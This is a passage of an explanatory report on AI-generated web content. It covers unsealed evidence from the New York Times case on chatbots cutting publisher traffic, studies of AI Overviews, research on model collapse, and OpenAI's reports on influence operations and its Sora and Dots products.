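On 17 September 2026 the publishers refiled a 92-page brief in the Times case with most of its redactions removed. It quotes an internal Microsoft document whose author wrote that the company's AI content strategy had started a "doom loop", as Koebler (2026) reported in *‘Doom Loop’*. The author expected it to harm Microsoft's own models as well as the web, because the products were undermining the businesses that supplied their material. (This is separate from model collapse, which is damage to models from training repeatedly on AI output.)

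The brief also quotes Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, who wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were already "largely substitutive" (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*). An OpenAI engineer testified that "no matter how prominently we show the links, users won't click".

Microsoft itself compared how often people followed links in ordinary Bing searches and in Bing Chat, its chatbot. Rijo's *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%* (2026) reports that the rates in Bing Chat were 87 to 93 per cent lower for the Times' sites, 83 to 91 per cent lower for the Daily News group, and 51 to 94 per cent lower for Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and Mashable.

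These figures don't mean that the Times lost nine-tenths of its readers, or even of its readers from Bing, though Koebler's statement that clicks "fully cratered" on Bing could easily give that impression. If a site gets 5 per cent of its visits from Bing, a fifth of those searches move to the chatbot, and the click-through rate for them falls by 90 per cent, the site loses 0.9 per cent of its visits (5 per cent × 20 per cent × 90 per cent).

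The comparison may also exaggerate the chatbot's effect, because people use the two products for different things. Someone who types "new york times" into a search box wants to visit the site and will almost certainly click, but few people would open a chatbot to do that. In a Microsoft survey that the brief cites, 37 per cent of respondents who used Copilot, the company's AI assistant, said they would otherwise have used ordinary web search, so most of them were not replacing a search.

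The brief's figure for Google is also hard to reconcile with outside data. The brief states that 27 per cent of Google users visit no other website during a search, compared with 88 per cent of ChatGPT users. But up to 68 per cent of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to another website, according to an analysis by the research firm SparkToro that UCLA Anderson Review cites. The brief's percentages may be based on users or whole sessions instead of single searches. If so, they may still be comparable with each other, but not with SparkToro's.

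### How OpenAI and Microsoft answered

The publishers' lawyers chose these extracts from a far larger set of documents and testimony to win a case, and other documents may contain different views. The most quoted person in the brief is Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, who predicted that people would see AI training as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". Constantin (2026) noted in *'The largest theft of labor in human history'* that Hecht is a research scientist, not a top executive. Microsoft said he was giving "one employee's individual perspective", according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Court Documents Show Microsoft and Open AI Know They're Killing the News* (2026). That reply doesn't address the "doom loop" document or the click data.

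Microsoft's main defence is that Copilot rarely copies the plaintiffs' news content. It told the court that 59,545 of 8.2 million Copilot conversations, or 0.7 per cent, shared at least 16 words with that content, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*. This is a reasonable answer to a claim that Copilot reproduces articles, but a chatbot can make a visit to the news site unnecessary without repeating 16 words of an article.

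OpenAI disputes that the publishers have lost any readers to ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed two weeks before the unsealing, its lawyers cite Avi Goldfarb, an economist they hired. He studied individual users' browsing and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the plaintiffs' sites. The plaintiffs' experts criticised his analysis but, according to OpenAI, produced no analysis of their own. OpenAI adds that the Times' revenue has grown, that the paper passed 12 million subscribers in 2025, and that nobody owns the facts in a news story.

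Goldfarb's result and Microsoft's click data could both be right. People may seldom click links in a chatbot yet visit the Times as often as before, if they mostly ask the chatbot about things they would never have looked up in the Times. The Times' finances are weaker evidence, because a paper with millions of subscribers depends less on search visitors than a small site funded by advertising. Ziff Davis, which depends more on advertising, wrote down the value of its health business by $54.8 million in August 2026 as advertising revenue fell, though that doesn't show that AI was the cause.

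According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the plaintiffs withdrew a key study in October 2026 after OpenAI pointed out that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this. The US Justice Department supports OpenAI in the case. In September, Judge Sidney Stein was expected to decide within months whether the case should go to trial, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

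### Measurements from outside the lawsuit

The best independent evidence is an experiment on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many search pages. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For a random group, the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up.

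Summaries appeared in about 42 per cent of searches. In those searches, people who saw the summary clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, against 0.61 for people whose summary was hidden, a reduction of 38 per cent. A later abstract by Agarwal (2026) gives the reduction as 39.8 per cent. The two groups searched equally often, so people who saw summaries didn't make up for the lost clicks with extra searches. They were also no more satisfied with their searches.

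The 38 per cent applies only to searches with a summary. If other searches would produce just as many clicks, the loss across all searches is about 16 per cent (42 per cent × 38 per cent). All the participants used Chrome on a desktop computer, and people on phones may behave differently.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, found a much smaller effect on Wikipedia. Google introduced the summaries in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany until 2025, so the researchers compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions. Average monthly visits from search engines fell by 15.7 per cent per English article, from 4,222 to 3,559, and by 10.8 per cent per German article, from 624 to 557, without the summaries. At the German rate of decline, the English articles would have had about 3,764 visits each, so the summaries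 appear to have reduced visits to them by 5.45 per cent. A comparison with French gave a reduction of 4.82 per cent.

Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their visits from search fell by 12 to 14 per cent, close to the experiment's rough figure of 16 per cent. The true American figure is probably a little lower, because Google extended the summaries to other countries during 2024. If search visits to the English articles had fallen only at the rate of the German ones, two-thirds of the decline would still have happened.

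The links inside the summaries bring few readers back. In browsing data from 900 US adults, people clicked on a cited source in about 1 per cent of visits to a page with a summary, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026).

News publishers have lost far more search traffic than Wikipedia did in 2024. Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40 per cent between July 2025 and July 2026, after falling by 20 per cent the year before, according to Chartbeat analytics data in Abu-Fadel's *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (2026). Together, the two falls left these publishers with 48 per cent of their original Google referrals. Small publishers suffered most, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Visits from ChatGPT more than tripled in 2025, but chatbots still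 supplied less than 1 per cent of publishers' page views.

AI probably caused a good part of this loss, but not all of it. US visits to top news sites fell by 30 per cent between November 2024 and August 2026, according to a chart in Flynn and Fischer's *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (2026), but the presidential election probably raised traffic in the first month. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, and AI Overviews existed for only the last of those three years. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70 per cent of its advertising revenue.

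A general loss of search traffic hurts expensive articles more than cheap ones. Suppose each article on the illustrative site gets half its views from search, and search visits fall by 40 per cent. A $50 article that used to get 12,000 views and earn $60 now gets 9,600 views, earns $48 and loses money. A five-cent article that used to get 30 views now gets 24 and still earns more than twice what it cost. So the publisher has a reason to drop the human writer even if readers like the two articles equally.

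### Do incentives explain it better than a plot?

Ordinary incentives explain most of what the strong version of the theory attributes to a plot. The same platforms pay thousands of strangers for the same things, so their content looks alike without any coordination. Imitation hobby sites, background music that only bots play and thousands of cheap podcasts also make more sense as ways to collect small payments than as ways to control a population.

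The "doom loop" document warned that Microsoft was damaging its own suppliers. It suggests that people inside the company foresaw the harm, not that they wanted it, because such a warning would make little sense if the harm were intended. Someone who already believes in a plot may still read the document as a confession.

Incentives don't rule out deliberate manipulation. Russian troll farms were real, and a government can now flood a debate with fake opinions as cheaply as a spammer can fill a website. Several governments and companies could run such campaigns at once, with opposing aims, without anyone controlling the internet as a whole.

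The amount of AI content people see also depends partly on decisions by a few identifiable companies. Google chose to put AI summaries above its links, and X chose to pay for engagement. Both could change those decisions. They have published their policies and answer to shareholders, which makes them much easier to investigate than the hidden operators described in IlluminatiPirate's thread.

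## Does AI-generated content make the internet worse?

AI-generated content has probably made the web more uniform and more cheerful, but researchers haven't shown that it has made the web less accurate. It probably won't ruin future AI models as long as developers keep training them on human writing too, though the models may lose some rare knowledge. The effects on people are harder to measure. Readers tend to trust a text less once they know AI helped write it, and a group of AI accounts can make an opinion look more popular than it is. AI also helps people who write in a second language.

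### Testing six common beliefs

Dolezal and colleagues classed about 35 per cent of new English pages as AI-written or AI-assisted, and used the same pages to test six beliefs about how AI text affects the web. For each belief, they chose a measure, calculated it for 33 monthly samples, and checked whether it rose or fell with the share of AI text. They also surveyed 853 US adults about the beliefs, with about 300 people answering on each.

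A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real relationship. Dolezal and colleagues counted p-values below 0.05 as significant.

| Belief | What they measured | Correlation with AI share | p-value | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 61% |
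| Writing is artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72% |
| False information is more common | Share of checked claims that were refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75% |
| Articles link to fewer sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 70% |
| Texts are longer but say less | How far a text can be compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 | 61% |
| Individual styles are disappearing | Overlap in three-letter sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83% |

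(The published survey shares for false information add up to 110 per cent, so at least one of them is a misprint.)

Only the first two correlations are significant. To compare meanings, Dolezal and colleagues used a language model that turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Pairs of AI-written pages had an average similarity of 0.070, a third higher than the 0.053 for human pages. But identical texts would score 1, so two AI-written pages typically still had little in common. The difference may also come from what people use AI for. If they use it mostly for marketing articles, those will resemble one another more than a random mix of human pages does, even if a human copywriter would have had the same ideas.

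The difference in tone is larger. AI-written pages had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for human-written pages. If AI wrote 35 per cent of pages and people went on writing as before, the average for all pages would rise from 0.34 to about 0.47. Here too, part of the difference may be because the AI pages include more advertising, which was already positive in tone before chatbots.

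A correlation across months is also weak evidence of cause, because the AI share rose through most of the period and would correlate with anything else that was rising. *Future of AI Models* (2025) reports that web texts were already becoming more alike before most people had used a chatbot, so part of the trend may be older.

### Better evidence that AI makes writing more alike

Experiments in which people and models revise the same text avoid the problem of AI and human pages covering different subjects. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared human revisions of a set of essays with revisions by three language models. People changed the meaning slightly and in many directions, while the models changed it more and all in the same direction.

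Similar evidence comes from real use at the petition site Change.org, which gave people in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI tool for drafting petitions before it gave the tool to Australians. In one week of December 2023, an AI-text detector flagged 68 per cent of petitions written with access to the tool and 28 per cent of Australian ones, according to *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025). The detector had flagged 9 per cent of a sample from before the tool existed, so these figures include some false positives. The tool made petitions more alike but no more successful.

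This and the essay experiment make it fairly likely that AI is narrowing the range of what people write, at least when many of them use the same few models for the same task.

### Why the accuracy test could have missed a decline

The result on false information is much less reassuring than it sounds because the sample was small. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini picked out up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people looked for evidence for or against them. Each person checked claims from five articles, or roughly 250 pages in total, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. That averages fewer than eight pages and at most 38 claims a month over 33 months.

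If 5 per cent of claims on human pages and 10 per cent of those on AI pages were false, and AI wrote 35 per cent of pages, the overall rate would be 6.75 per cent. The checkers would then refute about 2.6 claims a month instead of 1.9, a difference that would be hard to distinguish from chance. So this test could miss the difference even if AI text had twice the error rate of human text.

The test also covered only claims that could be clearly refuted, and GPT-4o-mini was instructed to leave out vague statements. Jonas Dolezal told 404 Media that AI might be "quietly increasing the volume of unverifiable claims".

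The other nonsignificant results are also weak evidence that nothing changed. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.34 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a modest effect. Three-letter sequences are a crude measure of style because they depend heavily on a text's subject. Two pages about mortgages share many sequences no matter who wrote the pages. Pew Research Center found that "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled in frequency, which suggests that some habits of style are spreading, but those habits would hardly affect this measure. Compression has a similar weakness. It detects repeated strings of letters, so it can miss the repetition in a padded article that makes the same point in different words.

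### What the public believes

Most of the adults surveyed believed all six claims. Agreement was highest, at 83 per cent, with the claim that individual styles are disappearing, though the web data didn't confirm it. The data did confirm that the range of ideas is shrinking, a claim with close to the lowest agreement.

The public could still be right. The survey asked people about the internet they use, and much of that is social media, which the sample of web pages doesn't represent. They may also notice things that letter sequences don't capture. But their answers varied with how they felt about AI. Among people who took a side, 91 per cent of those with a negative view of AI's effect on society agreed with the beliefs, compared with 71 per cent of everyone else. Agreement was also higher among people who rarely used AI (88 per cent) than among regular users (76 per cent). Someone who dislikes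 AI may blame it for bad writing that people have always produced, or may dislike it because of what they have read online.

### How model collapse works

Web pages are the largest source of training text for language models, as Visokay and colleagues note, so AI text published today will help train future models. This raises fears of model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose variety and accuracy.

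The simplest example uses a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes people's heights. It has a mean and a variance, which measures how spread out the values are. Someone could measure the heights of 100 people and fit a curve to them by calculating the sample's mean and variance. They would then throw the measurements away, draw 100 new heights from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat.

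The variance tends to shrink because the calculation measures each height's distance from the sample's own mean, which lies slightly closer to the sampled heights than the true mean does. With n samples in each round,

expected variance after t rounds = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t.

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by only 1 per cent per round, but after 100 rounds only about 37 per cent is left. This affects extreme values most. Originally, about one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations taller than average. On a curve with the same mean and 37 per cent of the variance, one person in nearly three million would be that tall.

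Rare facts can disappear in the same way. If one page in 1,000 mentions a certain disease and a developer samples 1,000 pages to train a model, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions it. In that case, the model won't write about the disease, and a later model trained only on its output can't learn about it.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the idea widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They used a slightly different formula for the variance, which corrects the 1 per cent loss and so keeps the expected variance the same in every round. They proved that the variance still falls to zero eventually. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, but multiplying by many such factors usually shrinks a number. For example, a 50 per cent rise followed by a 50 per cent fall leaves 75 per cent of the original.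 The average stays the same because the variance grows enormously in a few runs.

Shumailov and colleagues also trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next version on that, and so on. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original data, but only slightly when they kept a random 10 per cent. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

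### Keeping the original data

Developers don't delete the old web each time they train a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each round with adding the new AI text to everything collected before. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. When they replaced the data, the models got steadily worse. When they added to it, the models stayed as good or improved slightly. (The "real" stories in this experiment were themselves the work of OpenAI's models.)

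They also worked out why in a simple statistical model. If c is the error after one round, then

error after t rounds, replacing the data = c × t

error after t rounds, keeping all the data = at most c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²).

The second sum never exceeds 1.64, no matter how many rounds there are. The newest batch in round t is only 1/t of the data, so the mistakes it introduces matter less each round.

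More data alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced everything with AI text but let the dataset grow just as fast, the models still got worse, though more slowly. Even with the original data, models that generated faces kept the main differences between people but lost details such as glasses, and their error still rose slowly.

### Which case resembles real training?

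Real training differs from both cases because people keep publishing new work, and nobody labels all the AI text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied this unlabelled mixture of human and AI data for the normal distribution. If a developer starts with n original samples and keeps all the data, but every new sample comes from the model, at least 1 − 2/n of the variance remains on average. With 100 original samples, that is at least 98 per cent however many rounds follow, compared with 37 per cent after 100 rounds in which new data replaces the old.

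If each batch also contains any fixed share of new human data, the estimates eventually become exactly right. But AI data slows the process once it makes up more than half of each batch. If a is its share, then to halve the average squared error in the estimated mean, a developer needs to multiply the amount of data by

2^(1 / (2 × (1 − a))).

Getting the improvement that doubling the data would bring with human data alone takes 4 times as much data if AI makes up 75 per cent of each batch, 32 times at 90 per cent and about a million billion times at 99 per cent. Below 50 per cent, doubling the data is still enough.

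Graphite found that AI writes about half of new English articles, which is close to this threshold. Slightly exceeding it would change little, since at 60 per cent a developer would need about 2.4 times the data instead of twice. The formula also describes a single model learning from its own raw output, whereas AI text on the web comes from many models, and people choose what to publish and often correct it first.

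Experiments with neural networks support the general conclusion. In *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), a version of GPT-2 got much worse when trained only on its own output but improved when researchers added fresh human documents in every round. Turgeman and Tirer found that an image model improved on its first version whenever some of the new training images were real, although the improvement eventually stopped when a large share were AI-generated.

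Developers also put AI text into training data on purpose. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained over 1,000 models. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third AI-rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on AI-written textbooks did notably worse than those trained on plain web text, and a mixture with two-thirds textbooks was also worse. So the kind of AI text matters as well as the amount. The models had at most 3 billion parameters and went through only one round of training on AI text, so the experiment can't show what happens over many rounds.

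Some theoretical work is much more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 0.1 per cent AI data can stop a model from improving, however much data it is trained on. The two results differ mainly in their assumptions about the AI data. Turgeman and Tirer's model is refitted every round, so its output gets closer to the truth. In the pessimistic case, the AI data always contains the same mistakes, and a larger dataset repeats them. The web probably contains some of both, since newer models make fewer mistakes but pages written by older models stay online.

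The researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the model had got worse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped growing.

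Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline in AI models is unlikely because developers keep old data, collect more of it and filter it better. They expect models to lose some rare material, though they don't know how much or how quickly. Schaeffer and Kazdan co-wrote some of the papers they side with, but the premise that nobody deletes the old web is hard to dispute. AI models have also kept improving rapidly as AI text has spread across the web.

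The risk is greater for languages with little text online, according to *Position* (2026), a separate paper with the same short title. If a language has 10,000 human-written pages and someone publishes 20,000 machine-translated ones, two-thirds of the pages in that language are AI text. The same 20,000 pages would barely change the share in English. Filters may make this worse by removing unusual but authentic writing and keeping the AI text.

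The effect of training a model on AI text also depends on where that text came from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studied networks of models that learn from one another and found that a model trained entirely on AI data can avoid collapse if the model that produced the data had reliable sources. Collapse came from unstable sources, whose errors spread to every model downstream.

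### Trust and willingness to post

People can lose trust in a text even if nothing in it is false. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) describes a study in which readers were told that AI had helped to write a text after they had read it. Many then doubted the author's credibility or found the text less warm, even if they had liked it at first. In one case, AI had written only 20 per cent of the text. The reader thought it was well written, but felt that it "lacked a soul" after learning about the AI.

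Labelling news headlines as AI-generated has a similar effect. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with this label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling headlines false, so participants didn't treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false".

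Dolezal and colleagues fear "reality apathy", in which people eventually discount everything they read online. Their paper doesn't test this, and neither do these experiments. Lower trust in texts labelled as AI is different from lower trust in all texts, and it could even make readers value writing they know is human.

AI tools can get people to post more while making discussions worse. In 2025, Anders Giovanni Møller and colleagues put 680 Americans into small online discussion groups and gave some groups AI help, such as suggested replies. Some of the tools led people to write more, but participants found the discussions lower in quality and less authentic.

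Chatbots reduce participation more directly on sites where people answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, fell by about 25 per cent relative to similar sites. The comparison sites were Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where it was less useful. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who published this estimate in 2024, think people were asking the chatbot instead. If so, they left because they had an alternative, much as publishers lost readers to AI answers, not because AI posts had spoiled the site. The public still loses something, because a question answered in a private chat leaves no page for others to find.

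### False consensus

AI accounts can also mislead people about what others think. If 100 people in a discussion are evenly divided and one person adds 50 AI accounts to one side, two-thirds of the participants appear to support that side. Readers reasonably treat agreement among many strangers as evidence, because separate people are unlikely to make the same mistake. The 50 accounts should count as a single opinion, but readers can't tell that one person runs them.

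In 2024, Tianqi Song and colleagues tested whether several AI agents influence people more than one does, even when people know they are talking to AI. Participants discussed social issues with either one agent or several, and the researchers kept the content the same. People who talked to several agents felt more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' position. Someone who mistook the agents for people might feel even more pressure, though the experiment didn't test that.

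The University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit changed some people's minds by arguing with them individually, so they are evidence about persuasion rather than false consensus. No experiment has measured how far a large group of hidden AI accounts can shift opinion on a real platform, so it's unclear how much false consensus they create. Such an experiment would be hard to run ethically because the participants couldn't know about it.

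### Who benefits from AI-assisted writing

AI can help people join discussions they would otherwise avoid, particularly in a second language. Dolezal and colleagues mention this benefit but have no data on it. The best evidence comes from science, where most journals publish in English. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on papers posted online to estimate when each researcher began writing with AI. Those who did then posted more papers than similar researchers who didn't, by about a third on one large site and by more than half on two others. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increases, between 43 and 89 per cent.

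Researchers who adopted AI may have been about to become more productive anyway, so AI might not have caused the whole increase. More papers also don't necessarily mean better science. Kusumegi and colleagues found that polished, complex English used to be a sign of a stronger paper, but no longer was among papers written with AI. This change makes it harder for editors to judge a paper quickly. It is also fairer to good scientists whose awkward English may have led editors to underrate their work.

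The same help can change a writer's meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that models considerably altered the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar, and that they often changed the conclusion. Someone writing in a second language is less likely to notice these changes.

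## How far are Altman's own companies responsible?

OpenAI is partly responsible for the kind of account Altman complained about. People have used ChatGPT to write posts for fake accounts on X, and the company foresaw such misuse years before his complaint. But there is no good estimate of how much online AI text comes from OpenAI's models, and people could have produced a lot of it with other companies' models. Altman also co-founded a company that could gain if people worry about bots, which is a reason to check his claim but doesn't make it false.

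### How people reacted to the post

Many replies to Altman's post of 3 September 2025 blamed him. The most common, according to Landymore, was a photograph of the comedian Tim Robinson in a hot dog suit. It comes from a sketch in which Robinson's character has obviously crashed a hot-dog-themed car but insists that "we're all trying to find the guy who did this". Another user imitated ChatGPT's flattery and told Altman that he was "operating on a higher level".

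PC Gamer's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman dons metaphorical hot dog suit* (2025) compared him to an arsonist remarking on the heat. It also suggested he may have been trolling Elon Musk, who owns X and whose company xAI had recently sued OpenAI and Apple. The post is too short to rule that out. But five days later Altman wrote at some length about why the parts of X and Reddit that discuss AI felt fake, so he had probably thought seriously about the subject.

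The joke about the hot dog suit contains an argument:

1. OpenAI's models write a large part of the AI content online.
2. OpenAI could have foreseen this and done more to limit it.
3. OpenAI went on to launch products that add to it.
4. So OpenAI, and Altman as its chief executive, bear much of the responsibility.

### Whose models write the posts?

The studies that estimate how much of the web is AI-written don't break the total down by company. ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot, so it probably accounts for a large share of ordinary AI writing, such as a dog walker's home page. But a spammer who needs a million comments cares about the price, and may prefer a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can see what they are doing.

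The best direct evidence that ChatGPT's text ends up on fake accounts comes from OpenAI. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT users, probably in China, whose accounts the company had banned. One group seems to have worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. The group's members asked ChatGPT in Chinese to write short English comments, in the voices of ordinary Americans, complaining that data centres were raising electricity bills. X accounts that OpenAI considered probably fake then posted the comments with links to real news stories. The group also asked for code to automate log-ins and manage interactions on several platforms.

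The other group ordered short, colloquial comments in bulk, and one user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. This is close to what Altman described, although people still ordered the comments and decided what they should argue. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response.

OpenAI has a stake in this story because it needs data centres, and the report presents opposition to them as a target of Chinese manipulation. But OpenAI also wrote that the operators were exploiting existing concerns. The operators' few posts were ignored, and they give no reason to think that Americans who complain about their electricity bills are bots.

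OpenAI also examined a related set of X accounts, which falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised, and concluded that none of them appeared to have posted text from its models. So OpenAI can, at least sometimes, check whether public posts came from ChatGPT. It could in principle take a random sample of posts from X and estimate the minimum share that its models wrote. The estimate would miss some reworded posts, and users might object to OpenAI searching their chats. It would still be much better evidence than Altman's impression, but the June report doesn't include one.

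*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) covers two operations that OpenAI reported in October 2026. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

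The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of what it published seems to have been original work by local staff who didn't know who they worked for. An AI detector would have correctly classed that work as human, but would not have revealed the deception. In these two cases, the most successful material reached people through editors and researchers, while the mass-produced comments mostly failed.

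None of this shows what share of bot accounts use OpenAI's models. OpenAI investigates its own users, so a spammer who never uses ChatGPT won't appear in its reports. It also decides which cases to publish. Operators also combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

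### What OpenAI foresaw, and what it did

OpenAI foresaw the problem. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and warned that people could use such systems to impersonate others, automate spam and fill social media with fake content. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and released ChatGPT three years later. Documents unsealed in the New York Times case show that OpenAI's staff also foresaw damage to publishers.

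It is harder to judge how much OpenAI could have done about it. The company bans accounts, but usually after they have been posting for some time. It blocks users in China and Russia, who get round the block with VPNs, which hide their location. Its models refuse some requests, including the Chinese group's request for personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying. But a comment about electricity prices is harmless in itself. It becomes deceptive when someone posts it under a false identity, and the request to write it may give no sign of that.

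OpenAI could also have made ChatGPT's text easier to identify. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the company had built a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's choice of words, but hadn't released it. In a company survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. OpenAI also argued that people could remove the watermark by rewording the text with another model, and that watermarking might stigmatise people who write in a second language. These objections are reasonable, but a watermark would still have exposed careless spammers, such as whoever ran the fox8 network on Twitter.

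OpenAI has done more to label pictures and video. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports a March 2026 test in which LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models.

In an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson about a week after his post, Altman discussed who decides what ChatGPT will and won't do. "The person you should hold accountable is me," he said (Fortune, 2025). He was talking about the moral rules behind ChatGPT's answers, not about bots, but those rules also cover whether it will write 50 comments in the voices of 50 invented Americans.

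### Sora, Dots and a network for people

On 30 September 2025, 27 days after Altman's post about LLM-run accounts, OpenAI released Sora, an app with a TikTok-style feed of AI-generated videos. Altman wrote on his blog that it was easy to imagine everyone "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed", as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's new video generation tool Sora 2 is here*. (RL, or reinforcement learning, here means tuning the feed to whatever keeps people watching.) He also said OpenAI would close the app if it didn't improve users' lives, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app*.

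According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, and OpenAI hoped it would grow into a social network. But interest faded quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reported that new downloads fell by 32 per cent in December, normally a good month for apps.

Most users only watched videos. According to The Information, Altman told staff that 20 to 30 per cent of users had made videos and that most of those people had shared them privately. That means at most 10 to 15 per cent of users posted publicly.

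People using the Sora app knew that its videos were AI-generated, so it added AI content without necessarily deceiving anyone. Deception was more likely once the videos appeared elsewhere. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook* describes an account that kept posting invented immigration raids because Facebook's algorithm rewarded them. OpenAI supplied the tool, but the account's owner chose the subject and Facebook recommended the videos. In The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025), Alon Yamin, whose company Copyleaks sells AI detection, says platforms have no financial reason to restrict such videos while users keep clicking.

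OpenAI's safeguards on Sora were weak in places. When NewsGuard asked for videos supporting 20 false claims, Sora declined only four (*OpenAI’s Sora*). OpenAI restricted videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after families and an actors' union protested, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026 and shut the app on 26 April. It scheduled the service that let other companies' software generate Sora videos to close later, on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. It also dropped a plan to put video generation into ChatGPT (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*). OpenAI said it wanted to narrow its focus and save staff and computing power. It didn't concede that the critics were right about slop or say that Sora had failed Altman's test of improving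 lives.

In January 2026, Forbes reported that a small team at OpenAI was working on a social network for people only. The network might check users with Apple's Face ID or the eye scanner made for World, the identity project that Altman co-founded. The plan was at an early stage. If it worked, the network would keep out accounts that OpenAI's own models may help to run.

OpenAI's Dots are AI agents that can browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts their owner connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive plans and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). They will almost certainly add to bot traffic. They will also send AI-written messages under real people's names, so someone who gets a friendly email from an acquaintance may wonder who wrote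 it.

All these products came after Altman's post, so they can't have caused what he saw on X. They are better evidence of his priorities, since whatever concern he had about LLM-run accounts hasn't stopped him from launching products that produce AI content or act online for people.

### Would it have happened without OpenAI?

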